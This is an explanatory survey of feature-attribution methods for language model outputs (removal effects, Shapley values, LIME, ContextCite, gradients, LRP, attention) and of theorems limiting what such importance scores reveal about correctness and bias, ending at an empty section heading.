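# What feature-attribution explanations of language model outputs reveal about correctness and bias

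## What importance scores are and how they are computed

A feature-attribution explanation gives each part of a model's input a number, called an importance score or attribution, for how much that part influenced the output. For example, an explanation of the verdict "negative" on a film review might give the word "not" a large score and the word "the" a score near zero. A language model's input is a prompt, such as a question with some documents to read. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Almost all methods for computing importance scores are post-hoc, meaning they work on a finished model whose developers did not build it with such explanations in mind.

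Researchers developed these methods for classifiers, which return a label, and later applied them to models that write free text. The methods are appealing because high scores might point to the passage that led to a wrong answer, or to an applicant's name if a hiring recommendation relies on it.

An output is correct when it agrees with the facts, or with the reference answer if a benchmark supplies one. When the prompt includes a source document, people often apply a narrower standard and want the source to support each statement. The word "hallucination" covers both false and unsupported statements. An output is biased when it depends on someone's race, gender, religion or other group in a way that the task does not justify, and a word that marks such a group is a sensitive token. An omission is a failure to include input material that the task called for, such as an allergy missing from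 the summary of a medical record. Each of these properties depends on something outside the model, whether facts, a norm of equal treatment or the reader's needs. Because an importance score only relates the model's output to its input, inferring correctness or bias from scores requires a separate argument or measurement.

Importance scores can also be judged on faithfulness and plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Scores are faithful if they match what the model responds to, and plausible if they match what a person would consider important. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to ERASER, a benchmark that compared explanations with passages marked by human annotators. Suppose a model names a disease because it came last in a list of options. Scores that highlight the patient's symptoms would be plausible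 but unfaithful, while scores that highlight the disease's position in the list would be faithful even though a doctor would find them absurd.

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a model to generate a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support it. Importance scores are designed to be contributive. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement, though nothing in the document supports it. If a document contains a fact the model had already learned in training, removing the sentence that states it changes nothing, so the sentence gets a low contributive score even though it is good evidence.

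### Unit, target and baseline

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods can each be described by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the measurements as one number per feature. For text, one must first decide what counts as a feature. It helps to separate the choices that define the question (unit, target and baseline) from the rule that turns measurements into scores, because two methods can use the same rule for different questions.

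The unit is the part of the input that receives a score. It can be a token, a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole document. Small units locate an influence precisely, but there are many of them and they depend heavily on each other. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) argue for scoring sentences, since they consider a sentence the smallest complete proposition and a lone token ambiguous. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored both words and sentences, and found that their scores predicted the effect of removals less well for words. They suggest this may be because a statement can depend on many individual words, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

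The target is the single number about the output that the scores divide up. When the output is one token, the obvious target is its log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Another common target is a logit difference, which measures how strongly the model favours one token over another. Logits are the raw numbers the model computes for all candidate tokens before converting them to probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

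The baseline is whatever represents the absence of a unit. One can delete the unit, replace it with a placeholder such as a mask symbol, or set its internal representation to zeros. None of these is neutral. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deleting a sentence about Charlie can make a following "he" refer to John, which changes the meaning of the remaining text. Deletion also produces broken text that the model rarely saw in training, so its behaviour there may reveal little about its behaviour on the original. To avoid broken text, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, tried filling the gap with fluent text from BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words, but saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

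Shilpika and colleagues go further and average over every possible replacement. Their score for the token at position i is

A(i) = log ( P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with position i unknown) ).

They compute the denominator by summing the probability of the response with each vocabulary token t at position i, weighted by the probability of t given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so they use Bayes' rule to calculate these weights. In "the film was not good", averaging compares "not" with words that usually appear in that position, such as "very" or "really", whereas deletion compares it with no word at all. Covert and colleagues argue that this kind of averaging, over the values a feature is likely to take given the others, is the only form of removal consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It also requires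 a lot of computation, since the sum has a term for every token in the vocabulary.

### Taking words out and putting them in

Let v(S) be the target when only the units in the set S are present and the baseline stands in for the rest. The simplest score for a unit i is its removal effect, which many papers call leave-one-out:

removal effect of i = v(all units) − v(all units except i).

One runs the model on the complete input, then once more for each unit with that unit gone.

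In a hypothetical review, only the words "not" and "good" matter, and the target is the logit difference between "positive" and "negative". The target is 0 with neither word, +2 with "good" alone, −1 with "not" alone and −2 with both. Removing "good" from the full text moves the target from −2 to −1, so the removal effect of "good" is −2 − (−1) = −1. Removing "not" moves it from −2 to +2, so the removal effect of "not" is −4. The two effects add up to −5, although the target is −2, because both include the effect of combining the two words.

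The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this double counting. If the input is built up one unit at a time, a unit's Shapley value is the change in the target when that unit is added, averaged over all possible orders. Adding "good" first changes the target by +2, and adding it after "not" moves the target from −1 to −2, a change of −1, so its average is +0.5. The two changes for "not" are −1 and −4, which average −2.5. The scores add up to −2, which is the difference in the target between the full input and the empty one.

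So the score for "good" is −1 by one method and +0.5 by the other, and both are calculated correctly. The removal effect is the right score for an editor who wants to know what deleting only "good" will do, which is make the review read as less negative. The Shapley value averages the effect of "good" across all the partial versions of the sentence, including the one without "not", where "good" is strongly positive. A reader who doesn't know which method produced a score can get even the sign of the influence wrong.

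For n units the general formula is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction looks forbidding but only counts orders. As *Compositional RL* (2026) puts it in a derivation for teams of cooperating models, it is the share of all n! orders in which the members of S come before i and everything else comes after. A consequence is that every size of S carries the same total weight. A unit's effect when it is alone counts as much as its effect in the complete text.

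The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule with four properties. The scores sum to the total change in the target (efficiency). Units that contribute equally in every combination get equal scores, and a unit that never changes anything gets zero. If two targets are added together, each unit's score for the sum is the sum of its scores for the two targets. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that Shapley's theory sets the value of the empty set at zero, but a language model will still produce output from an empty prompt. They therefore measure the model's behaviour on the empty prompt and count all contributions relative to that baseline.

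Computing scores with these properties requires running the model on every subset of the input's units. Naudot and colleagues calculate that a direct implementation needs on the order of n × 2ⁿ model runs for n units, or 2ⁿ if it reuses the result for each subset. With reuse, ten units take 1,024 runs, which is manageable, but thirty sentences take more than a billion. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models reading financial text, still lists computation as a notable limitation.

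Practical versions therefore use fewer subsets. Naudot and colleagues slide a window over the text, compute Shapley values inside the window while keeping everything outside it in place, and average each unit's results over the windows that contain it. With ten units and a window of three, there are eight windows with eight subsets each, which takes 64 runs instead of 1,024. A window of one gives the removal effect, and a window as wide as the text gives the full Shapley value. For window sizes in between, the scores need not add up to the total, and two units with identical roles can receive different scores because they sit in different windows. L-SHAP, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapt, similarly varies only a unit's neighbours. With two neighbours on each side and at most two of them removed at once, there are eleven combinations to try per unit, regardless of the text's length.

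Random sampling is the other way to avoid running every subset. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) always includes the subsets that lack exactly one token and adds a random sample of others. It then scores each token by subtracting the average target without the token from the average target with it. The name suggests a Shapley estimate, but this method gives equal weight to every subset, whereas the Shapley formula gives equal weight to every subset size. With many tokens, nearly all subsets are of middling size, so the smallest and largest subsets have little effect on the score. The two weightings give the same scores for two tokens but can give different scores for three or more, even when one runs every subset.

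### Fitting a simple model to many random removals

Another family treats the scores as the coefficients of a regression. One removes random groups of units, records the target each time, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the target from which units were present:

v(S) ≈ b + w(1) z(1) + … + w(n) z(n),

with z(i) equal to 1 if unit i is in S and 0 if it is not. The weight w(i) is the score of unit i. This fitted formula is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model that is accurate, if all goes well, for inputs made by removing parts of this one.

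LIME, the best-known method of the kind, gives more weight to samples that resemble the original input, so that the surrogate is accurate close to it. How fast the weight should fall off is a matter of judgement. Kernel SHAP, in effect, makes that judgement by theory. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues set out, a subset with s of the n units present gets the weight

(n − 1) / ( C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ),

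where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size, and the fitted coefficients are then estimates of the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n, which forces the surrogate to be exact for the empty input and for the complete one. That is the summing property in another guise.

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, drops the weighting and aims for a surrogate that holds across all removals. It explains a response by the documents in the prompt, as follows:

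1. Split the documents into sentences and draw random subsets, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
2. For each subset, delete the other sentences and compute the probability p that the model would generate the original response.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), because a weighted sum can take any value and a probability cannot.
4. Fit the weighted sum with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

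The LASSO step reduces the number of runs needed. If a statement depends on only k of n sentences, that number grows in proportion to k log n, so a longer document needs few extra runs. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 runs sufficed for a context of 98 sentences. Computing removal effects would have taken 98 runs plus the original, and an average of 166 for the Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, one of their datasets. The saving assumes that few sentences matter. They checked this for a summarisation task and a question-answering task by removing sentences one at a time and counting those that changed the probability of the statement by a factor of two or more. The count was often small even when the context was long.

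A weighted sum also assumes that influences add, which they do not in "not good". Fitted to all four subsets with equal weight and no penalty, the best surrogate has b = 0.75, +0.5 for "good" and −2.5 for "not". The two word weights equal the Shapley values, as they must with only two units. But the surrogate predicts −1.25 for the full phrase when the true value is −2, and it misses each of the other three values by the same 0.75. The effects of whole sentences often come closer to adding. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that removing two influential sentences together had close to the sum of their separate effects. They expect the assumption to cause problems where several sentences repeat the same information, since the response then changes only when all of them are removed. A user can test for this by leaving a few random removals out of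 the fit and comparing the surrogate's predictions with the actual results, which few other kinds of score allow so directly.

### Working from inside the network

All the methods so far change the input and measure the effect on the target. Someone who has the model's weights can avoid most of the repeated runs by using the model's internal calculations.

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of the target with respect to an embedding states how fast the target would change if one nudged each of those numbers. Software computes the gradients for all tokens at once by working backwards through the network, a backward pass, at a cost similar to that of a few ordinary runs. The gradient norm adds up the absolute sizes of a token's gradients and so measures sensitivity without direction. Input times gradient multiplies each number in the embedding by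 its gradient and adds up the products:

score of i = x(i) · ∂v/∂x(i).

This keeps the sign. It is a linear estimate of the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero, so its implicit baseline is the zero vector.

Straight-line estimates are inaccurate for curved functions. Suppose the target for the film review is 2g − n − 3gn, where g and n represent "good" and "not" and each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). This formula reproduces all four values given earlier. When g and n are both 1, the gradient for "good" is 2 − 3 = −1 and the gradient for "not" is −1 − 3 = −4. Input times gradient gives the same scores as removing each word, since it depends only on how the target changes near the complete input.

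Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, average the gradient along the whole way from the baseline b to the input x:

score of i = (x(i) − b(i)) · average of ∂v/∂x(i) on the straight line from b to x.

In the example, both dials turn from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for "good" falls steadily from 2 to −1, averaging +0.5, while the gradient for "not" falls from −1 to −4, averaging −2.5. These averages equal the Shapley values, and they also sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Real networks don't follow such a simple formula, and integrated gradients and Shapley values generally differ. The earlier contrast between measuring at the complete input and averaging along the path to it still applies. In practice, the average is approximated using tens or hundreds of points along the line, each of which requires a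 forward and a backward pass. The intermediate points are blends of a word and a blank, which don't correspond to any text.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the model, but it computes shares of the output instead of the rates of change that gradient methods compute. After a normal run of the model, the chosen logit is treated as the total relevance. Each layer then distributes the relevance it received over the layer below, in proportion to what each lower neuron contributed. If two neurons contributed 3 and −1 to a sum of 2, and that sum received a relevance of 4, their shares are 6 and −2. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early adaptation of LRP to the transformer (the network design behind current language models), describes the governing principle that total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. The input tokens' scores therefore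 add up to the logit.

That guarantee is hard to maintain in transformers, because "in proportion to the contribution" has no obvious meaning at some of their steps. They multiply computed quantities by each other, rescale whole vectors, and pass values through curved functions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the rule for curved functions, which is to pass the relevance on unchanged, and notes that early implementations left out the feed-forward blocks altogether. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues presented in 2024, also supplies rules for the attention layers. Where the network multiplies attention weights by the content they select, for instance, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows that the whole procedure reduces to input times gradient,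 with the gradient modified at the steps that need special rules, and takes a single backward pass. These modifications are design decisions, because keeping the total relevance constant does not determine how it is divided. Two versions of LRP can therefore both keep the total constant and rank the words differently.

Attention weights are the cheapest scores and the most disputed. To process a token, a transformer layer computes a weight for each token it can draw on,

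weight of i = softmax( q · k(i) / √d ),

where q is a vector for the current position, k(i) is a vector for token i, d is their length, and softmax converts the results to positive numbers that sum to 1. The layer then mixes the tokens' content in these proportions. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads that do this in parallel, so one must combine the weights somehow. Cohen-Wang and colleagues average over all heads and layers. A refinement called attention rollout multiplies the layers' average weights together, in order to follow information that reaches its destination through intermediate tokens.

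Attention weights are never negative, so "good" could only receive a share of attention, not a signed score such as −1 or +0.5. They also have no target, so the weights at the position where the model writes its verdict are the same whether one asks about "positive" or "negative". A large weight on a token counts in full even if later layers ignore the token's content. For such reasons, researchers have long debated whether attention explains anything at all, a debate that Shilpika and colleagues summarise. Some newer methods combine attention with gradients to account for the target. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) multiplies a token's attention-derived weight by its content and by the gradient of the next token's logit, then sets negative results to zero. The resulting scores depend on the chosen output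 token but still cannot show that a word worked against it.

### When the output is a whole text

A one-word verdict has an obvious target. A summary of three sentences does not, and the choice matters more than it may seem.

If the model's probabilities are available, one can keep the original output fixed and measure how likely the model would be to write it from a reduced input. MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, takes the log-probability of each output token given the tokens before it and averages over the output. Averaging keeps long outputs from getting large scores merely because they are long. Many commercial models return only text. The alternative for these, which is worse, is to have the model write a new output from each reduced input and measure how similar it is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call any such conversion from text to a number a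 scalarizer. They tried the similarity of sentence embeddings, a token-by-token comparison named BERTScore, the probability of the original text according to a separate summarisation model, and the output of a model that predicts whether one text implies another.

These choices produce different rankings of the input. In their comparison, scores from the explained model's own log-probabilities clearly differed from all the text-only versions, and the agreement between any two versions changed with the task and model. They recommend log-probabilities when available, with BERTScore as the closest substitute in a summarisation test. Similarity scores need particular caution because two sentences that differ by one "not", or by one digit in a dose, can score as very similar on a general measure, and these may be the changes that matter for correctness.

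Long inputs need a second adjustment. MExGen scores whole sentences first, then splits only those with scores far from zero. Its version of LIME, C-LIME, uses ten runs per unit and removes at most three units at a time, so that the samples stay close to the original text. For summarisation with one of the models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues rescaled the sentence scores to lie between −1 and 1, selected up to three sentences with scores above 1/3 or below −1/3, and split these along grammatical lines into phrases of at most ten words. They then ran the procedure again on the mixture of whole sentences and phrases. For an article of 30 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word would take 6,000 runs. The sentence stage takes 300, and if three sentences yield four phrases each, the second stage has 39 units and takes 390. This shortcut can miss a sentence containing two strong phrases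 with opposite effects, because the sentence as a whole may score near zero.

Readers often want to know about one claim in an answer rather than the whole answer. For this, ContextCite uses the probability of the selected statement given the prompt and the response so far. The same batch of runs works for every statement in the response. But conditioning on the response so far can hide a document's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that someone was born in 1990 and is 34 years old. The birth year comes from the document, but the age follows from the birth year already in the response, so the document may get no credit for the age.

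Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability or nearly so, so the same prompt can yield different answers. This affects targets that compare newly written answers, but not targets that score a fixed text, since the probability of that text is the same on every run. Naudot and colleagues show that when answers vary, Shapley values are no longer guaranteed to sum to the target. When the scores of all units are summed, the value of each intermediate subset is added in some places and subtracted in others, and these terms cancel only if the value is the same every time. Suppose "good" alone yields +2.0 when computing the score for "good" but +1.6 when computing the score for "not". The scores are then +0.5 and −2.3, which sum to −1.8, while the target is −2.

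Their remedy is to run each subset once, store the answer and reuse it. All the Shapley properties then hold exactly, and fewer runs are needed. However, the scores then treat one random answer per subset as the model's typical behaviour. Averaging several answers per subset makes the scores steadier, but if the answers are drawn afresh each time, the sum of the scores is still slightly off. Storing the averages would make the scores steadier and keep the properties exact, but would take several times as many runs. In a small test, GPT-4.1 mini had to name a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. The stored version stayed closest to the ordinary Shapley scores as the number of symptoms changed. Removal effects fluctuated the most, and a window of three symptoms fell in between.

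Importance scores also depend on which alternative the chosen output is compared with. The answer to "Why did the model write *are*?" is largely that the sentence needed a verb, whereas "Why *are* rather than *is*?" is a question about number. In 2022 Yin and Neubig proposed contrastive explanations of this kind for language models, and the logit difference is the natural target for them. Suppose the prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", that removing "keys" would lower the logit of "are" by 3 and that of "is" by 0.5, and that removing "cabinet" would lower them by 1 and 1.8. With the logit of "are" as the target, both nouns have positive scores. With the difference as the target, "keys" scores +2.5 and "cabinet" −0.8, which shows that "cabinet" favoured the wrong verb. For removal effects, Shapley values and input times gradient, the contrastive score is one ordinary score minus the other,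 so it takes almost no extra computation. A contrast also removes an artefact of single-logit scores. A word that raised every logit by 5 would leave all probabilities unchanged, yet it would score 5 on any single logit and zero on any difference.

This property is useful for studying wrong answers because the alternative is often known, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice test or the other pronoun in a test for gender bias. It is less useful for a paragraph of free text, which has no single alternative.

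### Access and cost

The scores a user can compute depend first on the access the model's owner allows. Rezaee and colleagues distinguish access to the full network, to output probabilities, and to text alone. Probabilities for only the few most likely tokens may not be enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that removing part of the input can make the words of the original output very unlikely, and the user then needs the probabilities of those unlikely words.

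| Method | Access needed | Model runs for n units |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effects | Text or probabilities | n + 1 |
| Shapley values, all subsets stored | Text or probabilities | 2ⁿ |
| Shapley values in a window of w units | Text or probabilities | About 2ʷ × (n − w + 1) |
| LIME | Text or probabilities | Thousands by default |
| C-LIME (in MExGen) | Text or probabilities | About 10n per level |
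| ContextCite | Probabilities | 32 in the cheapest tested setting |
| Gradient norm, input times gradient | Full network | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Full network | Tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes |
| AttnLRP | Full network | One forward and one backward pass |
| Attention weights | Internal attention values | One forward pass |

The counts for methods that need the full network are per target, so explaining each token in a long answer multiplies them, whereas ContextCite needs only one set of runs for the whole response. Those runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, and a user can wait until an answer looks doubtful before starting them. Text-only methods take more computation than they appear to, because the model must write a complete new answer for every reduced input. Naudot and colleagues observe that this becomes a serious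 obstacle with models that reason at length before they answer.

Rezaee and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by shifting the computation to the training of a separate explainer. They collect a model's prompts and responses and train one network to distinguish genuine pairs, and parts of pairs, from mismatched ones. They then use that network to train a smaller one, which takes a prompt, a response and a selected output sentence, and marks the prompt sentences most likely to have influenced that output sentence. Once trained, the explainer needs no further runs of the original model. However, it mostly learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which responses, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational attribution rather than causal modelling. Measuring a removal effect takes one more run of the model, but it shows what the model did without the sentence.

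## What can be concluded from a set of scores by logic and mathematics

An importance score measures influence, which can lead to a right or wrong answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and includes the sentence "Parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1927". A model that hasn't learned the answer in training may use the sentence and reply "Canberra". It may also mix up which city Parliament left and reply "Melbourne". (If a typing error had swapped the two cities, a model that used the sentence correctly would also reply "Melbourne".) A model that learned the answer in training may reply "Canberra" without using the sentence. A model may also reply "Sydney", a common misconception, without using the sentence. The table gives invented probabilities for these four cases. The target is the log-probability of the answer the model gave.

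| What the model does | Answer | Probability with the sentence | Probability without it | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the sentence and reads it correctly | Canberra | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.1 |
| Uses the sentence and misreads it | Melbourne | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.1 |
| Ignores the sentence and remembers correctly | Canberra | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ignores the sentence and remembers wrongly | Sydney | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

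The score separates answers that depend on the sentence from answers that don't. Within either group, it can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because any rule that judges answers by score alone must judge answers with equal scores the same way. Scoring single words might add something, for instance that the answer depends mostly on "Melbourne", but one would still have to read the sentence to know that "Melbourne" is the wrong city to take from it. A high score is useful here mainly for identifying which sentence to check.

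A score of zero doesn't even prove that the model ignored the sentence, because the document may repeat the same fact elsewhere.

### Equal scores for opposite behaviour

If scores cannot establish truth, they might at least establish how the model would behave if the input were slightly different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods they cannot do this either, unless one knows more about the model. The family consists of methods with two properties:

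- A method is complete if the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Removal effects are not complete, as the film review in the previous section showed, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

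When there is only one feature, completeness alone determines its score. For example, the functions f(t) = t and f(t) = 4t − 3t² both equal 0 at the baseline t = 0 and 1 at the input t = 1, so every complete method gives t a score of 1 in both. But the slope at the input is 1 for the first function and −2 for the second, which peaks earlier, at t = 2/3. If t increases from 1 to 1.1, the first output rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.77. The score gives the net change in output from the baseline, which doesn't determine whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased slightly from its current value.

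The reverse also happens. Another function starts at 3 when t = 0, falls to 0.5 at t = 0.5 and then follows f(t) = t. It behaves exactly like the first function near the input, and its score is 1 − 3 = −2.

Suppose someone sees only the score of 1 and must say whether the output rises or falls as t increases. Both functions have this score, so the person must answer "rises" with the same probability p in both cases. They are right about the first function with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. The two success rates add up to 1, as they would with a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that if a test uses only the scores of a complete and linear method to distinguish any two local behaviours, the success rates it can guarantee add up to at most 1.

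The proof constructs a model with the desired behaviour in a small range around the input and any chosen score. Outside that range, the function bends up or down so that the output at the input exceeds the average output over the baseline by exactly that score. If the model responds only to this feature, a method that satisfies completeness and linearity must return the chosen score. The construction requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the small range and a class of models flexible enough to contain such functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second requirement.

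The result affects two common uses of scores. One is recourse, which means advising someone which way to change a feature to get a better decision. The other is finding spurious features, which affect the output but shouldn't. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the trial's outcome.

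Their proof is for features on a continuous scale, though they note that it extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values. A word in a prompt has thousands of possible replacements, and the same problem is easy to construct for prompts. Suppose two models assess a job application, with the logit difference between "hire" and "reject" as the target. Both give 0 when the name is deleted and 2 when it is "Emily". When it is "Greg", one model gives 2 and the other gives 5. The second model strongly favours Greg, yet "Emily" scores +2 against deletion in both models, which might even look like a preference for Emily. Using "Greg" as the baseline would expose the difference, since "Emily" would then score 0 in the first model and −3 in the second, but that amounts to swapping the names and comparing the outputs.

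Scores can mislead even when the model is very simple. Bilodeau and colleagues considered models of the form axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a bell curve. For the inputs and baselines they analysed, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the model's true local direction between a quarter and half of the time.

They also trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five with tabular data and three with images. For 20 examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted the results barely better than chance in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on the images, where each feature was a single pixel. None of the networks processed text, so the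 experiments provide little evidence about how often attribution scores for sentences mislead.

A plain gradient is by definition the local rate of change, so it is reliable for small enough changes to the input. How small depends on the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) made this dependence precise in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that was still possible given the original prediction alone.

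If a function is known to be a straight line, its output and gradient at one point determine its output everywhere. If the line can also have invisibly small wiggles, the gradient at a point may belong to a wiggle, and it no longer restricts the predictions on any finite sample of other inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that Shapley values on decision trees are similarly uninformative if the tree can have any depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit. Collecting more explanations doesn't help if the class of functions is rich enough, because any finite number of them still doesn't restrict the predictions on other inputs. They prove all these results for tabular data and leave language models to future work.

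### Why equally accurate models can have contradictory scores

The conclusions so far apply to one fixed model. People often want to draw wider conclusions, such as that a certain phrase matters for a task or that models trained on certain data rely on gender. These conclusions assume that another model trained equally well would have similar attribution scores.

A small example shows why it might not. Suppose that in every CV used for training, the pronoun "she" appears exactly when a women's college does. Let x₁ be 1 if the pronoun is present and 0 if not, and define x₂ the same way for the college. The following four models make identical predictions on all the training data, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal there. The scores are for a CV with both, relative to a baseline with neither.

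| Model | Score of the pronoun | Score of the college |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 2 | −1 |

Every score in the table is correct for its own model. The models work differently, as testing them on a CV with only one of the two features would show, and the training data don't determine which model one gets. Researchers call a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation describes one arbitrary member of such a set. It also cites a 2022 finding by Brunet and colleagues that models with nearly the same accuracy can assign scores of opposite sign to the same feature, as the last two rows of the table show for the college.

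Such disagreements are common in practice. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models on each of 81 datasets. In one example, a feature ranks first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another with nearly identical accuracy. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) looks only at cases where the models also agree on the prediction being explained. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons of Shapley scores, 35.4% of pairs had a rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one, and 0.68 between two tree-based models. None of these comparisons involved neural networks, but in a smaller test with pairs of neural networks, 34.4% had a correlation below 0.5.

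In one of Thackshanaramana's datasets, the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. For 200 people for whom two models made the same prediction, the linear model's scores were consistently highest for education, sex and age, while the tree model's were highest for marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor who checks whether "sex" is among the top three features would flag only the linear model. The tree model could still be relying on sex, because "relationship" in this dataset takes values such as "husband" and "wife".

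*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the scores of networks that predict the same class for the same input, using gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion (which covers up parts of the input) and LRP. Networks that differed only in their random initial weights often had markedly different scores.

### No ranking is faithful, stable and complete

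Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this kind of disagreement into a theorem about rankings. Their three requirements are:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties.

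"Complete" here has nothing to do with scores adding up, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by the word. (Caraker and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since Shapley values have both.)

To prove this, suppose training can produce one credit model in which income scores higher than debt, and another in which debt scores higher than income. A complete ranking must put either income or debt first. If it puts income first for the first model, stability requires the same order for the second, but faithfulness requires debt first there. If it puts debt first, the same contradiction arises with the first model. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful, whatever method produced the scores.

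Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every logical step. The central theorem needs no assumption except that two such models exist. Their more detailed results, such as how unevenly a certain kind of tree model divides credit between correlated features, rest on 16 further axioms. Translating an early version of these axioms into Lean exposed two contradictions, which they repaired. Lean cannot check whether real training runs fit the axioms, so experiments have to test that.

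Caraker and colleagues show that the order of importance of two correlated features varies between trained models if the features play interchangeable roles in the data and training involves chance but no built-in preference for either. Each order then comes up half the time. Correlation alone is not enough, although the paper's abstract suggests that it is. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between trained models, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance swapped in only 2%. A set of real loan data had three correlated pairs but no unstable ones, because one feature in each pair mattered much more. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order differed from the majority order in more than two of 20 training runs.

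Proxies cause trouble for fairness audits. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic without being one, as a postcode can for race. Suppose the postcode is correlated with income and about equally important to a lending model, and an audit reports a problem if the postcode outranks income. Caraker and colleagues prove that the probability of reporting a problem is close to 50% across training runs, so two auditors who each train their own copy of the model would reach opposite conclusions about half the time. In a simulation with 25 models, the main reason given for rejecting a loan applicant depended on which model produced the explanation for 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants.

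This objection is strong when a ranking from one model is used as evidence about a training procedure or next year's version of the model, but weaker when the aim is to audit a model already in use. That model has fixed weights, so a deterministic scoring method gives it the same ranking every time, and the ranking may be faithful to it. Even so, comparing the ranks of postcode and income is a poor test of discrimination, because a feature ranked second can still have a large effect.

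Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over many trained models, at least 25, and reporting ties between features that the average cannot separate. For the two measures of tumour size, averages over 25 models still gave conflicting orders 30% of the time, and the conflict disappeared only with 50 models. Training that many models is practical for small models of tabular data but hardly for a large language model.

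Caraker and colleagues offer little evidence on language models. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to classify film reviews and ranked neighbouring tokens by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of token pairs, including "not" and "bad", which swapped places in 40% of the comparisons between models. Five models give ten comparisons, so one model that ranks the two words differently from the other four is enough to produce that figure. Attention weights are also a doubtful measure of importance, and the paper calls the result suggestive, not an extension of the theorem.

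### What the theorems leave open

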